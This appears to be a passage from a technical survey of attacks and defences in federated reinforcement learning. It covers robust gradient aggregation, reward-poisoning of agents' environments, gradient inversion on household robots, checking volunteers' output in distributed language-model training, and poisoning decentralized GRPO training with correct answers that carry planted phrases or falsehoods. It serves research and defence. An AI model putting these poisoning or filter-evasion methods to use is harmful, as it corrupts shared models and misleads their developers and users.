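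In federated reinforcement learning, agents keep their trajectories and share only updates. Qi and colleagues adapt the terms "horizontal" and "vertical" from federated learning, replacing samples, features and labels with environments, states and actions. In the horizontal form, agents have the same kinds of states and actions but different environments, like self-driving cars on different roads. In the vertical form, agents share one environment but observe different parts of it, like the components of an electricity grid. A server can compare updates from two cars, but the median of contributions from a solar panel and a battery would be meaningless, so defences that look for outliers don't carry over directly to the vertical form.

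Developers can also spread a language model's reinforcement learning across volunteers' machines. Copies of the model on these machines generate answers to training prompts, and the machines can exchange text instead of gradients.

### Why an unusual update may be honest

Robust aggregation works best when honest clients send similar updates, but policy gradients are very noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and a single weight controls that probability through a logistic function. A earns 10 and B earns 9. The basic policy gradient method multiplies the reward by the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, so each trial gives a gradient estimate of $+5$ or $-4.5$. The true gradient is their average, $+0.25$, which favours A.

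If each client averages 100 trials, about 31% of honest clients will still send an update that favours B. Krum's guarantee for three malicious clients out of ten required the true gradient to be about nine times as large as the typical error. To reach that ratio here, each client would need about 29,000 trials per round. Subtracting the average reward before multiplying happens to remove all the noise in this example, and practical algorithms do something similar. In a long task, however, much noise remains because chance at later steps also affects the return.

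Differences between environments also make outliers harder to judge. A robot on a slippery floor may need to slow down when the others should speed up, so its honest gradient points opposite to theirs. Even if the robot shared some records, they would not show how the floor responds to actions the robot hasn't tried.

Each new policy also changes the data that every client collects, so the server can't judge new gradients by earlier ones. If the latest policy leads one delivery robot to a shortcut, the robot's returns may jump and its gradient may look extreme. A filter could then discard that gradient even if it was the most useful update of the round.

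### A filter for noisy gradients

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents FedPG-BR, a method for this setting. In each round, every agent collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy and sends the server the average gradient. The paper assumes that no trajectory's gradient is further than $\sigma$ from the true one, so any two honest gradients lie within $2\sigma$ of each other.

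The server first finds every gradient that is within $2\sigma$ of more than half of the submitted gradients. It averages these and takes the one closest to the average as a reference. Then it discards every gradient more than $2\sigma$ from the reference and averages the rest. The rule is designed to keep all the honest gradients and to ensure that any malicious gradient it keeps is at most $3\sigma$ from the true gradient.

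Batch averages vary less than single trajectories, so the server tries a stricter threshold before falling back on $2\sigma$. With $K$ agents, $B$ trajectories each and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, this threshold is

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{B}}.$$

For ten agents with 100 trajectories each and $\delta = 1/5{,}000$, it comes to about $0.96\sigma$. That can still allow an attacker to send a gradient far from the true one. In the example with two actions, $\sigma$ is 4.75, or 19 times the true gradient.

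FedPG-BR tolerates any share $\alpha$ of faulty agents below half. Let $\epsilon$ be the target for the squared length of the true gradient, which approaches zero as training settles. Ignoring constants, the number of trajectories each agent needs is at most

$$\frac{K^{-2/3} + \alpha^{4/3}}{\epsilon^{5/3}}.$$

Ten honest agents would each need about 22% of the trajectories that an agent would need alone. If three of the ten are faulty, each would need about 42%. With 1,000 agents and the same proportion of faulty ones, each would still need 21%, because adding agents shrinks only the first term in the numerator. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the final policy is good, since a gradient can be close to zero at a poor policy too.

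Fan and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them faulty, on three simulated control tasks. The faulty agents sent random vectors, acted at random, or reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ordinary federated methods did worse under these faults than one agent training alone, and agents that acted at random stopped these methods from learning at all. FedPG-BR did about as well with the three faulty agents as with ten honest ones. Its performance dropped slightly when the three attackers knew its filter and worked together to stay just inside the filter's limits.

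*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced a much more damaging attack, the Normalized attack, which tries to turn the combined update as far as possible from its original direction. FedPG-BR had withstood its designers' own strongest attack but failed against this one, just as defences for image classifiers have failed against attacks developed by others. On CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the attack cut FedPG-BR's score from 500 to 101.4. An ensemble, in which several trained policies choose each action together, restored it to 500.

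Fan and colleagues assume that all agents face copies of the same environment, which excludes the robot on the slippery floor. Their server also collects its own trajectories between rounds. It could do this in a simulator, but a server that coordinates ten hospitals treats no patients and so could not collect trajectories from real care. A related method, in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024), needs no central server and has a bound on the number of samples required.

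### Honest training in a false environment

An attacker can also falsify an agent's observations or rewards without changing its software. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who buys a networked device that takes part in training and feeds false signals to its sensors. The device then computes its update correctly, but from false data.

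Checking a device's computation doesn't reveal that an attacker has falsified the trajectory it recorded. A cryptographic proof or trusted hardware can confirm that the device ran the right program on that trajectory, and rerunning the program would give the same update, but the server has no correct trajectory for comparison. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control or a trusted test of the resulting policy might reveal the problem.

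If a device runs unmodified software, an attacker who falsifies its environment can't produce every possible update, but this restriction can be weak in reinforcement learning. In the basic policy gradient method, doubling every reward doubles the gradient, so an attacker who can falsify rewards freely can make the update as large as they like. The device's software can prevent this by limiting rewards to a plausible range. The server can't, because it never sees the rewards.

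Ma and colleagues studied attacks that change rewards within a fixed limit, measured as the Euclidean distance between the true and false reward sequences. The attacker works out how each reward affects the agent's training objective and shifts the rewards in the direction that lowers that objective. Some algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and share it with the server. Against these algorithms, the attacker trains a second, private critic on the true rewards, uses it to find the most harmful changes, and spreads false estimates through the shared critic.

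They prove that this can lower the shared objective when one agent is malicious, every agent takes a single local step and the server uses a plain average. The proof covers one poisoned round and requires a condition on the gradients that doesn't always hold. In their experiments, which ran for 200 rounds with 50 local steps each, one attacker with a budget of 1 could poison systems of three or four agents. The effect was clear on CartPole but weak on a similar balancing task. Random changes to the rewards usually did less harm than the attack.

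With a budget of 100, one attacker could poison a system of 100 agents. Spread evenly over 300 steps, that budget changes each reward by about 5.8. CartPole normally gives a reward of 1 per step, so a range check on the device would easily catch the change. A budget of 1 spread the same way changes each reward by about 0.06, which is harder to notice, but the attack then needs a larger share of the agents. On CartPole, a fixed proportion of attackers remained sufficient as the system grew from 4 to 100 agents.

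As a defence, Ma and colleagues had the server run each submitted policy for ten episodes and weight it by its average reward. If an honest policy scores 200 and a poisoned one 50, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the attacker keeps a fifth of the influence. This helped in tests with two agents, but the results stayed below those of clean training, and HalfCheetah remained vulnerable. The formula also fails when a score is negative, which can happen on HalfCheetah. Scores of 100 and −50 would give weights of 2 and −1. Even with a better formula, an honest agent from an unusual environment could lose influence because its policy scores poorly in the server's test.

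### What agents' gradients reveal

Gradient inversion also works on reinforcement learners. In a deep Q-network, the action can be the easiest part to recover. The network's last layer has one output for each action, and training on a single step adjusts only the output for the action the agent took. If the gradients for the last layer's biases are $(0, -0.8, 0)$ for left, forward and right, the robot must have gone forward. If the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and target values, its derivative is twice that difference, so the server can also work out that the target was 0.4 higher than the prediction.

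In *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, Li, Ding and Zhao (2023) used this method on 240 samples from simulated homes and identified every action correctly. They also reconstructed what the robot's cameras saw. On a scale where 1 means identical, the colour images had an average structural similarity of 0.73 to the originals, enough for a person to recognise the room. Depth images, which can reveal a room's size, scored 0.81, or 0.91 when the robot had no colour camera. A variant of the attack also worked on a policy gradient method, though the reconstructed colour images were worse.

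These results are close to a worst case because each gradient came from a single step and the network had just been initialised. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructions need small batches.

Recovering a reward and the next state is harder because different experiences can produce the same gradient. The target value in Q-learning is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 10 gives a target of 10. A reward of 5.5 followed by a state worth 5 gives the same target, so an attacker can match the gradient exactly and still recover the wrong reward and next state.

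He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, use prior knowledge to narrow the possibilities. Their attack penalises guesses that contain unlikely states, out-of-range rewards, or next states that don't fit a model of the environment. For example, an attacker who knows that rewards never exceed 1 can rule out a reward of 5.5. The attacker has about 0.3% of the training data and a pre-trained model of the dynamics. The attack recovered states, actions and rewards more accurately than four methods designed for ordinary federated learning. But an attacker who already has a model of the dynamics doesn't need the gradient to reveal them, so the experiment is weak evidence that gradients expose an unknown environment.

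Batch size affected reconstruction here too. On the video game *Pong*, reconstruction often failed with more than three samples in a batch, but on the simulated robot Hopper, whose state is a short list of numbers, errors were still small with ten. Secure aggregation should make the attack even harder.

He and Anle also tested random noise as a defence. The table gives the range of results for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

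| Variance of the noise | Policy's score | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 90–109 | 79–84% |
| 0.0001 | 86–102 | 76–80% |
| 0.001 | 68–90 | 63–71% |
| 0.01 | 35–43 | 10–14% |
| 0.1 | 20–35 | 2–10% |

Raising the setting from 0.001 to 0.01 stopped most of the leak but lowered the policies' scores by 40% to 53%. No setting gave both good privacy and a good policy. He and Anle describe their work as the first on reconstructing data in federated reinforcement learning, but Li and colleagues had already attacked individual agents' gradients with federated training in mind.

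### Checking answers from strangers' machines

Reinforcement learning suits volunteers' computers because most of the work can consist of generating answers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a language model with 32 billion parameters using answers generated on volunteers' machines. A trusted cluster then used those answers to update the model with GRPO. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the model. Volunteers never submitted gradients, so they had no model updates to poison.

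A volunteer might still save money by running a smaller model. To prevent this, each machine had to send a compact record of the model's internal activity at every 32nd token. A trusted validator ran the finished answer through the correct model and compared the activity. Checking could be up to 100 times faster than generation, because the validator could process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one at a time. Making the records slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%.

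This proof does not show that the correct model generated the text. Someone could cheat by generating the answer with a small model and then passing it through the large one to obtain a valid record. The validator therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token. Too many improbable tokens suggested that the large model had not generated the text.

Volunteers could not choose easy questions, because a formula assigned questions based on each machine's address and earlier submissions. The validator also rejected answers that stopped suspiciously early. It checked a random sample of submissions, and a machine that failed a check lost money and its place in the pool. If the validator checks 10% of submissions and always catches cheating in those it checks, the penalty must exceed nine times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. That may deter a volunteer who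 wants to save money, but a saboteur may be willing to lose it.

Volunteers still had to trust Prime Intellect, which ran the servers that coordinated the work and distributed the weights. The system also relied on volunteers to report rewards honestly, because their machines ran the code that the model wrote and the validator checked only that the reported rewards fell within a permitted range. A machine that reported a reward of 1 for a wrong program would pass that check.

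Checking is harder when volunteers also help update the model. *SENTINEL* (2026) considers training in which each machine handles a few of a model's layers and passes its results to the next machine. Verifiers compare these results with a running average. The method detected malicious machines with F1 scores, which account for both missed attackers and false alarms, above 90%.

### Poisoned answers that are correct

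*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a version of GRPO in which every machine trains its own model on answers from the whole group. An attacker submits correct answers that also contain something harmful, and GRPO reinforces the harmful part along with the rest of the answer.

Suppose a group contains twelve answers to one question, including three correct but poisoned answers from an attacker. If three of the nine honest answers are also correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1, and half of the reinforced answers are poisoned. If no honest answer is correct, only the attacker's three are reinforced, with an advantage of 1.73 each. If all twelve are correct, the models learn nothing from them. The attack therefore works best on questions that the models can't yet solve.

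In the main experiments, three honest models trained with one malicious participant. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the attack also succeeded in further tests on models with 3 billion. The table covers two defences. One checks that every token was among the model's 50 most likely choices, and the other uses a larger language model to judge each answer.

| What the attacker planted | Result without a defence | Token check | Judge |
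|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | In almost 100% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| Use of the attacker's code library | In over 50% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Not stopped | Unlearned after about 50 rounds |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The token check fails on the false sum because "5" is plausible enough to be among the top 50 tokens. It fails on long answers because the model wrote them itself, and the attacker only selected the longest correct ones. The check also requires all participants to have the same model. In a setup that Blagoev and colleagues did not build, participants would also use the same public random seeds, and their hardware would give identical results. Anyone could then regenerate an answer exactly, so the attacker could no longer edit or select answers.

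The judge accepted only about 4% of answers with the planted phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the correct reference solutions. A judge with more than twice as many parameters accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase, so a bigger judge isn't necessarily better. The experiments did not include an attacker who tries to manipulate the judge.

Filtering out unusual rewards, as robust aggregation does with unusual model updates, doesn't help because a poisoned answer earns the same reward as any other correct answer. Early in training, filtering may also remove the only correct answer, which the model needs to learn from.

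The attack's success also depends on how the work is divided among machines. If every machine contributes some answers to every question, the attack fails when the attacker's share is very low. But a small share does almost as much harm when each machine answers its own questions, because the attacker then controls every answer in a group, including the wrong ones that make the poisoned answers look good by comparison. The attack with the false sum also required the attacker to choose suitable questions, which Prime Intellect's formula would have prevented.

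A reward for keeping to a target length could help against long answers. *INTELLECT-2* included one so that users could control how long the model thinks, and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below the target. A correct answer 2,000 tokens too long would score 0.4 instead of 1. Nobody seems to have tested this against the attack.

### Two wrong entries in the table

The table by Lei and colleagues lists "No" for reinforcement learning under both "handling distributed data" and "model poisoning". Both entries are fair for a single agent under one operator, since nobody else holds data or submits updates. If the operator runs parallel copies of the agent, the data may be spread over many machines, but the operator still controls them all.

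Both of the table's entries for federated reinforcement learning are wrong. Qi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, the year before the table first appeared. In the same year, Fan and colleagues tested agents that sent reversed gradients, which is model poisoning in the strict sense.

The poisoned GRPO answers contradict only the entry on distributed data. They are data poisoning, because the participants exchange text and each computes its own update. An agent that trains honestly in a false environment is also a case of data poisoning, even though it sends the server a model update. A defence against model poisoning that only checks whether a client followed the training procedure would accept that update.
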